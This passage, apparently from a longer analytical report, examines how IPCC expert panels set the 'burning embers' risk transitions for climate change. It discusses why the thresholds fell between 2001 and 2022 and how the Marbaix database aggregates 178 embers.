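The land report had one panel of eight experts. Chapter 16 had a separate panel for each reason for concern and listed 29 different people in all. O'Neill and colleagues say each panel had five to seven members, but they name ten people for unique and threatened systems. The lists include facilitators who knew the subject as well as the experts who answered the questions, which may explain the difference.

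Every expert is listed with an IPCC chapter, so they were again authors judging evidence for their own assessment. They were more specialised than the land panel. All six members of the panel on large-scale singular events came from Working Group I, which covers the physical climate, as did four of the five on extreme weather. Physical scientists are well placed to judge when an ice sheet becomes unstable or how much hotter heatwaves will get, but they have less of an advantage in judging whether the consequences for people are "severe and widespread", the standard for red.

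Zommers and colleagues had recommended a moderator who was neither a participant nor a chapter author, but Rachel Warren, one of the three facilitators for Chapter 16, was also a lead author of the chapter. She led the panel on the distribution of impacts and is listed on two other panels. She may not have answered the questions in all three, but because the facilitators collected everyone's private answers, it would have been better if no facilitator had a view of their own to defend.

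### Briefing, private answers and discussion

The main addition to the land procedure was a briefing before the first round. The land experts had started with different ideas about what counts as adaptation. In 2022, each panel first agreed on which risks belonged to its bar and how much adaptation to assume. The experts also received a glossary, the criteria for key risks, the IPCC's guidance on confidence, summaries of observed and projected impacts, tables of relevant studies, and the papers themselves.

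The chapter team worked out which level of global warming each study referred to, so the panels did not have to convert between baselines. This made the tables more consistent, but any mistake in the conversion would have reached every panel. The team encouraged the experts to suggest further studies and use their own knowledge, and placed the final list of literature in a public archive.

In the first round, each expert filled in a form alone. For each of the three transitions, experts were asked for the lowest temperature, the highest temperature and a best estimate, with a confidence rating and reasons for each. For bars that combine several kinds of harm, they could answer only for the kinds they knew best. The facilitators then removed the names and sent the results back to the panel.

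In the second round, the experts defended their figures under their own names in an online discussion. As in SHELF, they were supposed to reason like impartial observers. The two rounds took about four to six weeks.

| | Land report (2019) | Reasons for concern (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | one, with eight experts | five, with five to ten names each |
| Definitions of risk levels | ranges of numbers | descriptions in words |
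| Rounds of private answers | two | one |
| Group discussion | after the private rounds | before and after the private round |
| Assumed society or adaptation | separate embers for two possible futures | little or no additional adaptation |

Two of these differences matter most. The land experts submitted a second set of anonymous figures before their discussion. The 2022 experts could reconsider their figures before theirs, but nobody collected the revised ones, so any change of mind happened either in private or in front of colleagues, whose seniority could influence it.

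The land experts had also defined the risk levels differently, agreeing on numbers of people or hectares for each level, while the 2022 panels used only the verbal definitions. With five panels, this leaves more room for inconsistency, because ecologists judging reefs and physicists judging ocean currents may have different ideas of "severe". In the chapter itself, *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues also sorted more than 120 key risks into eight groups and used numerical thresholds for severity where they could, but they did not extend those thresholds to the embers.

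Chapter 16 authors who had not taken part in the elicitation reviewed the results and changed none of the temperatures. The supplement contains the agreed temperatures and the questions on the form, but not the experts' first-round answers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the experts on a panel started out half a degree apart or two degrees apart.

### The transitions for the five reasons for concern

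The table gives each transition's range in °C above 1850–1900, with the best estimate in brackets and then the confidence rating.

| Reason for concern | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.4–0.7 (0.5), very high | 0.7–1.2 (0.9), very high | 1.2–2.0 (1.5), high |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5–0.7 (0.5), very high | 1.0–1.5 (1.2), high | 1.8–2.5 (2.0), medium |
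| Distribution of impacts | 0.7–1.0 (0.8), high | 1.5–2.0 (1.8), medium | 2.0–3.5 (3.0), medium |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.0–1.5 (1.3), medium | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7), medium |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.7–1.0 (0.9), high | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.0 (none given), low |

At 2 °C of warming, the bar for unique and threatened systems is purple. The bar for extreme weather is halfway from red to purple, the bar for the distribution of impacts is red, and the other two are halfway from yellow to red. Within each bar, confidence stays the same or falls from one transition to the next, probably because the world has already experienced the temperatures at which the lower transitions occur.

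### The evidence for high and very high risk

For unique and threatened systems, the panel based the transition to high risk mostly on damage that had already happened. In 2015 and 2016, when global warming was about 0.9 °C, half the coral died on shallow reefs in the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef. Two years later, the number of new corals settling there was 11% of the long-term average. Arctic sea ice in late summer and early autumn covered 25% less area in the 2010s than in 1979–1988. Scientists had also attributed the first extinctions to climate change, including those of the golden toad and the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent from a small Australian island.

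Very high risk also requires a limited ability to adapt. The panel considered whether people could protect threatened species by expanding nature reserves or restoring habitats. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a reserve can't help a species when the climate it needs disappears from a mountaintop, or when the ice it lives on melts. The experts thought efforts large enough to make much difference were infeasible, and a global expansion of protected land would compete with food production.

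The panel put the start of this transition at 1.2 °C, roughly the warming at the time, because reefs were already degrading. The best estimate of 1.5 °C relies on projections, mainly that reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at that temperature. In one study of 34,000 insect species, 6% would lose more than half of their climatically suitable range at 1.5 °C and 18% would at 2 °C. The Arctic Ocean would be practically ice-free in some Septembers at warming between 1.5 and 2 °C.

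The case for high risk from extreme weather is a list of disasters, including the Russian heatwave and the Amazon drought of 2010, the simultaneous heatwaves in Europe, North America and Asia in 2018, and the Australian bushfires of 2019. One study found that six types of extreme event affected 2.3 times as many people at 1 °C of warming as before industrialisation. Severe extremes with widespread effects were now happening at least once a year, which the panel took to meet the definition of red. This is a better basis than the projection of hot days that the 2014 team used.

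The best estimate for this transition, 1.2 °C, was also the panel's figure for present warming. The diagram, however, has a dashed line at 1.09 °C, the average for 2011–2020. A reader who compares the bar with the line will conclude that the world has not yet reached the halfway point, although according to the chapter's text it has.

Beyond that point, the panel had to rely on projections. At 1.5 °C, for instance, it projected that heavy rain and flooding would become more intense and frequent in most regions of Africa and Asia. The panel put the transition to very high risk at 1.8–2.5 °C, with only medium confidence.

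On the remaining three bars, the transition to high risk starts at 1.5 °C, so past disasters could not settle where to place it. Some of the chapter's other findings fit the panels' temperatures. For example, O'Neill and colleagues project that water management will start to reach hard limits, beyond which no further measures are available, at 3 °C. That is also the best estimate for very high risk on the distribution bar. The match may be a coincidence, but purple should cover harms such as a water shortage that nobody can manage.

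For singular events, the panel also had to weigh harm in the distant future. The chapter's general rule was that slow risks count for less than imminent ones, but very large and irreversible changes can still matter a great deal even if they are far off. The chapter didn't quantify how much less a metre of sea-level rise counts if it arrives in 2300 instead of 2100. Two experts could agree on the physics of an ice sheet and still place the transition to purple at temperatures a degree apart, so it isn't surprising that the panel gave no best estimate here.

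### Two ranges for one transition

The panel on global aggregate impacts placed the transition to very high risk between 2.5 and 4.5 °C, with medium confidence. When asked for a best estimate, it gave a narrower range of 2.7–3.7 °C instead of a single temperature. These are presumably the two ranges that Marbaix and colleagues noticed, with more confidence in the wider one.

The panel's difficulty probably arises because the bar combines money, lives, species and damaged ecosystems, which needn't reach very high risk at the same temperature. Authors elsewhere in the 2022 report judged the risk to biodiversity to be very high at about 2.1 °C, where they projected that more than 20% of species would become endangered. A bar for species alone would therefore turn purple before this one starts to. The other harms must have raised the combined threshold, by an amount that depends on how much weight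 each expert gave them.

The form also shows why a wider range can have a higher confidence rating. Experts used it to give the lowest and highest temperatures in which they had at least medium confidence or, if they preferred, high or very high confidence. An expert could therefore raise the rating by widening the range. For someone who wants to avoid very high risk, the lower end of the wider range, 2.5 °C, is more relevant than the middle of the narrower one.

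The diagram shows none of this. When the chapter team drew the ember, it entered a single midpoint of 3.2 °C, halfway between 2.7 and 3.7 °C. Someone who measures the bar will find that midpoint, but the panel never gave it as its best estimate. The team entered no midpoint for singular events.

The form and the diagram treat a transition differently. The form defined the best estimate as the temperature that the transition is equally likely to lie above or below, which assumes that the risk changes level at one temperature and that the experts are unsure where. The diagram still blends its colours as it did in 2001, as if the risk rose gradually.

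The final numbers aren't quite like estimates of uncertain points either. For extreme weather, the best estimate for moderate risk is 0.5 °C, which is also the lowest value, so the range doesn't allow for a transition below the best estimate. In six of the ten places where one transition follows another on the five bars, the first ends at exactly the temperature where the next begins. Uncertain estimates would sometimes overlap, which colours on a bar can't do. The panels may have adjusted their ranges to fit the diagram, so it is safer to read each range as the limits a panel agreed on than as an interval with a known chance of being right.

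### Embers for regions, sectors and levels of adaptation

Other chapters used the format for much narrower subjects. In *Technical Summary Supplementary Material*, Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues list 34 key risks with embers in the report's summary figures, not counting the five reasons for concern. Fifteen relate to ecosystems and health worldwide, with subjects such as wildfire, kelp forests and malaria. The other 19 are regional and include food production in Africa, krill fishing in the Antarctic and Lyme disease in North America.

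These embers don't all assume the same amount of adaptation. For the reasons for concern, O’Neill and colleagues had defined four levels:

- **None:** people do little or nothing beyond what they do now.
- **Low:** they make small, local and mostly slow changes to existing practices.
- **Medium:** they coordinate their efforts more widely and begin to try new approaches.
- **High:** they do nearly everything possible, including rapid changes in laws and behaviour.

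The panels judged only the two lowest levels, so their bars show roughly what happens if societies carry on as they are, and can't show how much harm a serious effort would prevent.

The Europe chapter shows how hard these levels are to apply. The summary figures include its embers for coastal flooding, heat, and water scarcity in the south-east. These subjects were chosen using the criteria for key risks, and Marbaix and colleagues cite the chapter as one that explicitly connects its information on risks to each ember and transition. The ember for water scarcity assumes low adaptation, while the one for coastal flooding assumes "low to medium adaptation (keeping coastal protection as it is now)".

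That phrase could mean that European countries leave their dikes at the present height while the sea rises. On chapter 16's scale, this would count as no adaptation, because nobody does anything new. The phrase could also mean that countries keep today's standard of protection, so that a town protected against a once-in-a-century flood still has that protection in 2100. They would then have to keep raising the dikes, at great expense, and the risk would grow much more slowly with warming. These two readings could lead to quite different bars, so the experts need to agree on what people will build before they can place the colours.

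The health chapter handled adaptation differently. For deaths and illness from heat, for example, it used three of the shared socioeconomic pathways, a standard set of storylines about how population, wealth and inequality might develop. It found that the choice of pathway significantly changes the temperature at which the risks accelerate. But a pathway describes how hard it would be for a society to adapt, not how much it actually adapts. For instance, a rich country that could easily afford to prepare for heatwaves might still not do so.

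Some embers make very specific assumptions. The one for cod and pollock in the Bering Sea assumes that managers keep the present cap on the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish. A fisheries official can use this ember directly, but comparing it with Europe's flood ember is much harder, because red may reflect weak adaptation in one and a risk that remains despite active management in the other.

### Regions without embers

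The embers in the summary figures cover the world unevenly. None is specific to Asia, where most people live, or to Central and South America, small islands or mountain regions, although the report included a separate paper on mountains. North America has an ember for tourism, including snowmobiling and cross-country skiing. Marbaix and colleagues estimate that the regional embers cover only about half of the world.

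A missing bar doesn't mean low risk. In the same supplement, Pörtner and colleagues report with high confidence that climate change has already increased flood damage and damage to infrastructure in inland mountain regions. They also have high confidence that it has harmed fisheries, water supplies and the economy on small islands, and very high confidence that land species in Central and South America have shifted their ranges.

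A team can colour the bottom of a bar yellow with proof of past damage alone. To place red and purple, it also needs studies of what would happen at 2 or 3 °C, experts who can compare very different harms, and several weeks for the elicitation. These colours are therefore harder to place for regions with fewer published projections, some of which are among the most vulnerable to climate change.

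## Why the same warming came to be judged riskier

In 2014, the IPCC coloured the bar for global aggregate impacts plain yellow at 2 °C of global warming. In 2022, the bar was halfway from yellow to red at that temperature. The other four bars also reached high risk at lower temperatures in 2022 than in 2014, and most had been shifting to lower temperatures since 2001.

The same warming may have come to be judged riskier because scientists learned that harm starts at lower levels of warming than they had thought. But the definitions of the colours, the temperature baseline and the people making the judgments changed too, and experts may also have become more willing to call the same harm severe. The published record can rule out some of these explanations, but not all.

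### One baseline for all the diagrams

The IPCC plotted the 2001 bars against warming after 1990 and estimated the warming up to then at about 0.6 °C. Comparing them with later bars requires adding 0.6 °C, so a colour change drawn at 2 °C in 2001 corresponds to 2.6 °C above pre-industrial levels. Marbaix and colleagues caution that the 2001 report used a slightly different 19th-century baseline, which may make the converted figure wrong by up to about 0.1 °C.

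A second error comes from reading temperatures off the older figures. The IPCC has published complete numbers for its embers only since 2018, so researchers had to measure where the colours change on earlier diagrams. They put the results in two public datasets from the Université catholique de Louvain. *Dataset regarding the « Reasons for concern » about climate change* (2023) covers 2001 to 2018 and describes its values as approximations, not IPCC data. *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* (2023) adds the 2022 bars and contains the numbers needed to redraw all five sets on one scale. Marbaix and colleagues estimate the reading error at about 0.1 °C. Even if both errors are in the same direction, they shift a 2001 temperature by only about 0.2 °C.

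The IPCC also relied on the Louvain reconstruction for a figure in its 2023 Synthesis Report, and lists it among the sources on the figure's data page (IPCC, 2025). The figure shows the 2014 and 2022 bars side by side, with lines joining the midpoints between moderate and high risk.

### How far the bars moved

The table shows the midpoint between moderate and high risk in the two most recent full assessments, in °C above pre-industrial levels. The 2014 figures are single temperatures or the middles of ranges that O'Neill and colleagues gave in writing, so they contain no error from reading values off a diagram. The 2022 figures are the panels' best estimates.

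| Reason for concern | 2014 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1.35 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Extreme weather events | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Distribution of impacts | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Global aggregate impacts | 3.6 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Large-scale singular events | 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

The largest shift on any single bar, the one for large-scale singular events, began earlier. According to Zommers and colleagues, the threshold for high risk fell from about 5.5 °C in the 2001 diagram (about 4.9 °C on its original axis) to less than 2 °C in the 2018 report.

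In 2009, Andreas Fischlin published a comparison of the original diagram and its first revision. He reduced each diagram to one indicative number, the average midpoint between moderate and high risk, which fell from 2.85 °C in 2001 to 1.5 °C in 2009. Zommers and colleagues, who include Fischlin, quote this comparison.

Zommers and colleagues don't state the baseline for the 2001 and 2009 averages, but it is probably not pre-industrial. Mastrandrea and Schneider also found a median of 2.85 °C for the 2001 bars, measured from about the year 2000. If the 2009 average of 1.5 °C were measured from pre-industrial temperatures, the average would have risen by 0.8 °C by 2014, but Zommers and colleagues describe only slight increases. Adding 0.6 °C to convert the first two averages to a pre-industrial baseline gives about 3.5 °C in 2001 and 2.1 °C in 2009, compared with 2.3 °C in 2014 and 1.6 °C in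 2022. The fall between 2001 and 2009 is 1.35 °C on either baseline.

The midpoint of the singular-events bar fell by 3.5 °C between 2001 and 2022, which is more than a third of the total fall across the five bars. The average fall therefore partly reflects developments in ice-sheet research, so it is not purely evidence that climate risks in general are worse than scientists thought.

### Bars that stayed put or moved up

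Up to 2018, the transitions to moderate and to high risk stayed fairly stable over several reports for unique systems and for the distribution of impacts. Much of the new research on these subjects made the authors more confident in judgments they had already made. Between 2007 and 2014, for example, scientists learned more about how warming and acidification together damage corals over the long term.

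On the bar for extreme weather, the risk levels moved the other way between 2009 and 2014, to somewhat higher temperatures. Zommers and colleagues suggest that the 2014 team had clearer criteria and matched temperatures to harms more precisely. They think the new requirement to attribute impacts to climate change probably also lowered the judged risk at low levels of warming, because storms and droughts happen without climate change too.

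Another reversal came after 2018, when the start of the transition to high risk from singular events moved from 1.0 °C in the 2018 report to 1.5 °C in 2022. *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* links this at least partly to a new assessment of the risks from ice sheets. The two teams may also have considered different events. The 2018 team considered the El Niño cycle and the Southern Ocean's uptake of carbon as well as ice sheets and Atlantic currents, whereas the Met Office's *Reasons for concern* describes the 2022 judgment as focusing on ice sheets, the Amazon forest and coral reefs.

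Small differences from the 2001 diagram deserve little weight in either direction. The 2001 assessment mostly sorted its evidence into bands a degree or more wide, so a shift of 0.3 °C on a bar could easily result from imprecise drawing, though this can't explain a shift of 3.5 °C.

### Changes in the temperature record

The choice of baseline can't have produced the downward trend. Leaving the 2001 bars unconverted would make their transitions look 0.6 °C too low, so the fall since then would look too small.

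The IPCC also revised its estimate of past warming between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, after scientists corrected biases in the data and improved their treatment of regions with few measurements. Marbaix and colleagues explain that, with the new estimate, the impacts assessed in 2014 would correspond to temperatures 0.08 °C higher. The 2014 midpoint for extreme weather would then be 1.68 °C instead of 1.6 °C, which makes the fall to 1.2 °C slightly larger. Marbaix and colleagues compare this correction with much larger shifts, of roughly 1 °C, on several transitions. The correction matters more on the distribution bar, where the midpoint moved by only 0.3 °C, but it would make that fall larger too, so it cannot explain it.

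Models usually report air temperature everywhere, while the observed record uses water temperature over the oceans. Air temperature rises faster than water temperature in the models, but observations don't clearly show this, so the IPCC treats the two measures as equivalent, with an uncertainty of about 10%. At 3.6 °C of warming, that uncertainty is 0.36 °C, less than a quarter of the fall in the bar for global aggregate impacts.

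### New evidence on ice sheets and extremes

The case that new evidence raised the assessed risk is strongest for singular events. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the main reason for changing this bar since 2007 was evidence from the last interglacial, a warm period roughly 125,000 years ago. Ice sheets shrank then, although the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. If that much warming was enough to shrink them, a threshold of 5 °C is hard to defend.

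By 2018, observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was in the early stages of marine ice-sheet instability, a retreat that can sustain itself once the edge of the ice pulls back onto deeper seabed. Zommers and colleagues cite six studies for the change in this bar. Four cover either Greenland or Antarctica, and the other two cover both or sea level. All six appeared between 2012 and 2018, too late for the 2001 report.

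Still, the interglacial evidence shows how much warming can melt an ice sheet but gives little indication of how fast. The loss could take a thousand years. If later teams gave such distant harm more weight than the 2001 authors had, the bar's colours would have shifted to lower temperatures even without the new physics.

For the other bars, Zommers and colleagues rely largely on explanations from the people who redrew them. The 2009 paper attributed its higher rating for extreme weather to more information on how extremes were changing and the damage they caused. For the distribution of impacts, it cited better knowledge of which regions and groups were most at risk, especially in Africa. In 2023 the IPCC likewise attributed the changes since 2014 to new evidence and knowledge.

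These explanations are plausible but incomplete. If each team's midpoint had been its best guess, equally likely to be too high or too low, later research should have raised the midpoints about as often as it lowered them, but most went down. So the earlier temperatures were probably too high on average, given what the authors could have expected research to find. Perhaps the authors coloured a bar only where studies had already demonstrated harm, which would make unstudied risks look low.

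The 2022 panels were asked for a best estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low. If they managed that, the next assessment should raise their transition temperatures about as often as it lowers them. If the temperatures fall again on all five bars, that would suggest that IPCC authors still wait for proof before assigning a higher risk colour, or that their standards are changing. Five related bars are a small sample, but the test requires no extra work.

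### Changed definitions

The biggest change to the definitions came in 2014, when the IPCC tied yellow to detected impacts, set criteria for red and added purple at the top. Authors may have saved red for the worst outcomes when it was the highest level, then used it more freely once purple was available. People who place items on a scale tend to spread them over the available categories, and Zommers and colleagues mention a related bias in expert elicitation.

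Changed wording can't account for most of the trend, because the timing doesn't fit well. The average midpoint had already fallen by 1.35 °C by 2009, before the diagrams used purple, and it rose slightly in 2014. Between 2014 and 2022 it fell by 0.7 °C under essentially the same definitions. Changed wording probably contributed to individual shifts, such as the rise for extreme weather.

Changed assumptions about adaptation may better explain part of the recent fall. In 2014 and earlier, IPCC authors considered adaptation and vulnerability only as far as the underlying studies did. In 2022, they explicitly assumed little or no additional adaptation. If some of the studies behind the 2014 bars had farmers switching crops or cities raising their dikes, removing those measures would lower the temperature at which risk becomes high, even with no new knowledge about the climate.

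The assumption would matter most for bars about human losses, and the bar that moved furthest, global aggregate impacts, includes economic damage. But that bar also covers biodiversity, where people can do less to adapt, and nobody has worked out how much of its 1.6 °C shift comes from the assumption.

### Risks that turn yellow only after the harm

Under the 2014 rule, yellow requires detected impacts, so the bar stays white until scientists detect the harm, even if it has already begun. Detection takes time because scientists need long records to distinguish a trend from natural swings, and someone must have kept those records and studied them.

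Suppose a kind of harm begins at 0.5 °C of warming but can't be distinguished from natural variation until 0.9 °C. A team assessing it at 0.7 °C of warming can't detect it yet, so they leave the bar white up to at least 0.7 °C. The next team, working at 0.9 °C, uses new studies to trace the first harm back to 0.5 °C. The start of yellow drops by at least 0.2 °C, although the temperature at which the harm begins hasn't changed.

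This rule applies to the first transition on all five bars from 2014 onwards. The main exception is global aggregate impacts in 2014, where the transition was based on projections because there were no detected impacts to use. White had a looser meaning in 2001 and 2009, so comparing first transitions from those years with later ones partly compares two different rules.

The rule should lower these transitions over time, but they hardly moved between 2014 and 2022. The midpoint fell from 0.6 to 0.5 °C for extreme weather and from 1.1 to 0.9 °C for singular events. It rose from 0.6 to 0.8 °C for the distribution of impacts and from 1.1 to 1.3 °C for global aggregate impacts. For unique systems, the 2014 assessment placed the transition only as below recent temperatures, which is consistent with the 2022 figure of 0.5 °C.

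So the experts changed their judgments much less where they could check them against past damage than where they had to project future damage. This fits the view that new evidence drove the change, since the most remained to be learned about future damage, but it also fits the view that standards shifted, since experts had the most freedom in judging it.

Red does not formally require detected harm, but in 2022 the IPCC relied largely on observed damage to place two of the transitions to red. It set the midpoints at 0.9 °C for unique systems and 1.2 °C for extreme weather, mainly because of coral deaths and weather disasters that had already happened, some of them after the 2014 report.

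A government that waited for these two bars to reach the halfway point to red would therefore have found out only once warming had reached that level. The other three midpoints still depended on projections.

### Different authors

Only two of the 2007 chapter's nineteen authors had worked on its 2001 predecessor. On this evidence alone, the first and largest revision could reflect a new group's stricter standards.

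Turnover was smaller among the people who published the redrawn bars in 2009. *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* lists fifteen authors for the 2009 paper in its references. Six of them, including Joel Smith and Stephen Schneider, are also listed as drafters of the 2001 Summary for Policymakers, which printed the first coloured version. Smith also led the 2001 chapter. At least some of the people who lowered the thresholds had therefore helped present the higher ones, so either the evidence or their own standards must have changed.

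Later teams were also mostly new. Only one of the 2014 chapter's seven lead authors, Michael Oppenheimer, had co-written the 2009 paper. Two of the seven, Brian O'Neill and Rachel Warren, were among the 2022 chapter's fourteen authors.

If new authors differed only in their personal standards, some would be stricter and others more relaxed, and the bars would move up about as often as down. In 2022, five panels each set the midpoint of one bar's transition from moderate to high risk, and all five midpoints were lower than in 2014. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, independently of the others, the chance of all five moving down would be 1 in 32. The true chance is higher because the panels shared a briefing and a few members, but chance differences between people are still a weak explanation for a trend that lasted two decades.

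### Drifting standards

Climate scientists across the field may have come to regard the same loss as more serious, after years of reading about such losses or because colleagues and governments had started to treat 2 °C as dangerous. Such a change in attitude would affect new and returning authors alike, so the judgments of five separate panels would move in the same direction despite the turnover of authors.

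The 2022 panel's choice of examples suggests that judgment did change. To justify high risk from extreme weather, the panel cited disasters including the Russian heatwave and Amazon drought of 2010. The 2014 team could have known about both, yet placed high risk at around 1.6 °C. Perhaps the impact studies came out too late for that team, or the disasters of 2018 and 2019 led the 2022 panel to judge the risk higher. But the two teams may also have disagreed about how bad some of the same events were.

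The questions governments ask can have a similar effect. The 2018 report had to concentrate on present warming, 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and assessed risks only up to fairly low levels of warming. Experts who spend months looking for differences between 1.5 and 2 °C will probably find some, and may place their transitions there. In 2022, three of the five transitions to high risk started at exactly 1.5 °C, a figure that appears in the Paris Agreement but has no special physical significance. Since researchers had published many studies comparing these two temperatures, the clustering could reflect where the evidence was, where the experts expected to see a change, or both.

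On the other hand, each team could see the previous bars, which may have limited the shifts, because people who start from an existing number tend to adjust it too little. If so, the published shifts understate how much the evidence had changed.

Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science and a broader literature explain most of the differences between assessments. They also say that a full analysis of the causes was beyond the scope of their review, and that it is "critical to ensure" that new science drives the changes, not differences in method or author bias. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research centre where one of the co-authors worked, made a much stronger claim when it announced the review. It said the trend "was not related to methodological variations or author bias", which the review had not tested.

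### Old evidence for new experts

To separate the effect of new evidence from that of changed judgment, researchers could give a panel of today's experts the studies available in 2014, along with the 2014 definitions and assumptions about adaptation, and ask them to place the transitions without seeing the old bars. The panel would then receive the newer studies and repeat the exercise.

For singular events, the published midpoint fell from 2.8 to 2.0 °C. Suppose a new panel put it at 2.7 °C using only the old evidence and at 2.0 °C after reading the newer evidence. New evidence would account for 0.7 °C of the 0.8 °C fall. If the panel had instead chosen 2.1 °C with the old evidence, most of the fall would come from a change in judgment or in how people applied the definitions. The test would need several panels, because a single one might differ from the 2014 team by chance.

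The obvious difficulty is hindsight. A reef biologist can't forget the bleaching of 2016, and it would probably influence how they read a 2013 study of heat stress. The organisers could remove dates and place names from the summaries and recruit experts in risk assessment from medicine or engineering, who know less about the outcome, but they would be worse at judging whether a study is sound. It might help to have climate scientists first check the quality of the old studies and outsiders then decide which losses count as severe.

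It would also be useful to ask surviving members of the earlier teams to judge the new evidence by their old standards, although they would have to remember them. The 2001 team left no record of its procedure, so a convincing test of the largest revision may no longer be possible.

Zommers and colleagues did not attempt such a study in 2020, and nobody appears to have published one since. Running one for the next revision would be much easier because the 2022 team archived its literature list and published its questions and definitions. The IPCC could ask the Seventh Assessment's experts to judge the 2022 evidence before they see anything newer. That would add a round to an already crowded schedule, but the IPCC could start with one bar. Singular events would be a good choice because its threshold has moved the furthest.

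## 2020–2026: the embers as data, and what they leave out

Only the five reasons for concern have been through several IPCC assessments, so any study of how the judgments changed has very few bars to compare. Researchers have much more material for comparing risks with each other. Marbaix and colleagues put every ember the IPCC had published into one public database, which lets researchers count and average them.

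The database holds 178 embers, according to the supplement to *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC "burning embers"*. Twenty-five of them represent the five reasons for concern, each judged five times. The IPCC secretariat agreed to an open licence, but the file includes a notice that the database is not an IPCC product.

Compiling the data also exposed gaps. Marbaix and colleagues left a 2018 ember on ocean carbon uptake out of their analysis because the numbers for one transition appeared inconsistent. They could describe only some of the embers in words because many chapters did not link their text to particular transitions. The reasoning behind some bars may survive only in private records of the elicitation.

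### The typical ember turns red by about 2 °C

The main analysis covers 121 embers from the Sixth Assessment cycle, 57 global and 64 regional. It leaves out the reasons for concern and any ember that assumes high adaptation. Marbaix and colleagues scored each risk level as 0 (undetectable), 1 (moderate), 2 (high) or 3 (very high), with fractions for the transitions. They then calculated the median score across the embers at each temperature.

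The median risk level for the regional embers rises from moderate at 1.5 °C to high at 2 °C, while the median for the global ones reaches high at 2.3 °C. This shows only that at least half of the embers have reached red by the end of the range. The paper's abstract describes it as half of the assessed risk levels increasing from moderate to high between those temperatures, which a reader could easily take to mean that half of the embers change from yellow to red within the range. About a third are already at least halfway to red at 1.5 °C, and a little under 10% are at least halfway to purple.

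Half of the embers reach moderate risk at about 1 °C of warming, which the world has already passed. The regional median begins to move into very high risk (purple) above 2.5 °C and reaches it at around 3.2 °C.

These are shares of the risks that IPCC authors chose to draw, and they may differ from the shares for climate risks in general. Most chapters include embers only for key risks, which probably raises the share of red bars. The ocean embers include some for habitats where nobody expected severe risk, such as deep-sea vents and abyssal plains, and those embers are still close to white at 3 °C.

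The database also covers regions unevenly, with 19 embers from the chapter on North America and three from the chapter on Africa. Marbaix and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with equal weight for each chapter, or for each figure in two of the special reports, and got very similar results. So the result doesn't depend on a few chapters with many embers, although reweighting can't fill the gap for continents that have none.

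### Averaging three embers

The index allows a mean as well as a median, but the mean relies on a much stronger assumption. The table shows three invented embers at two levels of warming.

| Warming | Fishery | Heat deaths | Reef | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | undetectable (0) | moderate (1) | high (2) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 °C | moderate (1) | high (2) | very high (3) | 2 | 2 |

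At 2.5 °C, the mean is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2, which is high risk. This calculation treats the steps between levels as equal, so high risk counts twice as much as moderate risk. The IPCC's definitions don't support that, because they only put the levels in order.

Suppose instead that each level above moderate is three times as bad as the one below, so the four levels score 0, 1, 3 and 9. The mean at 1.5 °C is then (0 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 1.3, and at 2.5 °C it is (1 + 3 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3. The mean now more than triples between the two temperatures instead of doubling. At 2.5 °C it is also about a fifth of the way from high to very high, although the new scores don't change the colours of the three embers.

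The median comes from the ember for heat deaths in every case, because changing the levels' scores doesn't change their order. That ember is moderate at 1.5 °C and high at 2.5 °C.

The spacing can still affect the median slightly when the number of embers is even, because the median is then the average of the middle two. If one of those were moderate and the other very high, equal steps would put the median at high, while the second set of scores would put it a third of the way from high to very high. With dozens of embers, the middle two are usually close together, so this hardly matters.

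However, the median does not reflect much of what happens at the extremes. If the reef in the example stayed at high risk at 2.5 °C instead of reaching very high, the median would be the same. Using it also assumes that "high" means the same thing on every bar, so that risks to fisheries and risks of death can be ranked together. Marbaix and colleagues warn that two risks at the same level aren't necessarily equally worrying, because the harms differ in kind and their relative importance depends on people's values.

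The mean is useful here only for showing how fast risk rises. Near 1.5 to 2 °C, the mean increases by about one level for each extra degree of warming. A UN document from 2015 had reached the same conclusion from the Fifth Assessment's bars. Although the rates agree, the temperatures at which the bars for the reasons for concern start to change colour had fallen considerably since the Fifth Assessment.

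### A partly independent check

Marbaix and colleagues compared their medians for the regional embers with the bar for the distribution of impacts, and their medians for the global embers with the bar for global aggregate impacts. Separate panels had judged these two reasons for concern directly.

The agreement is close. The regional median changes from moderate to high risk between 1.5 and 2 °C, exactly the range the panel on distribution chose. For the global embers, the range is 1.5–2.3 °C, compared with the panel's 1.5–2.5 °C. The transition to very high risk matches less well, with the regional median at 2.5–3.2 °C and the panel's range at 2.0–3.5 °C.

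Marbaix and colleagues call this a "partly independent analysis" and accept that some of the match may be due to chance. It is independent in that different groups answered different questions. A chapter team judging wildfire or malaria didn't have to think about the total harm to the world. But the panels were made up of IPCC authors from the same assessment cycle, working from much of the same evidence.

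The check would therefore probably have revealed a panel that differed greatly from the chapters. It couldn't reveal a mistake present in both, such as one that arose because the published studies underestimated a particular kind of damage. It also provides little evidence about the other three reasons for concern. For example, a median of bars on crops, fish and health can't test a judgment about when an ice sheet becomes unstable.

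### Confidence in each colour change

About 40% of the transitions have high or very high confidence, but the share varies greatly by colour. The table sums Marbaix and colleagues' counts for the global and regional embers.

| Transition | Low | Medium | High | Very high | High or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 8 | 36 | 66 | 11 | 64% |
| Moderate to high | 14 | 63 | 41 | 1 | 35% |
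| High to very high | 26 | 53 | 18 | 2 | 20% |

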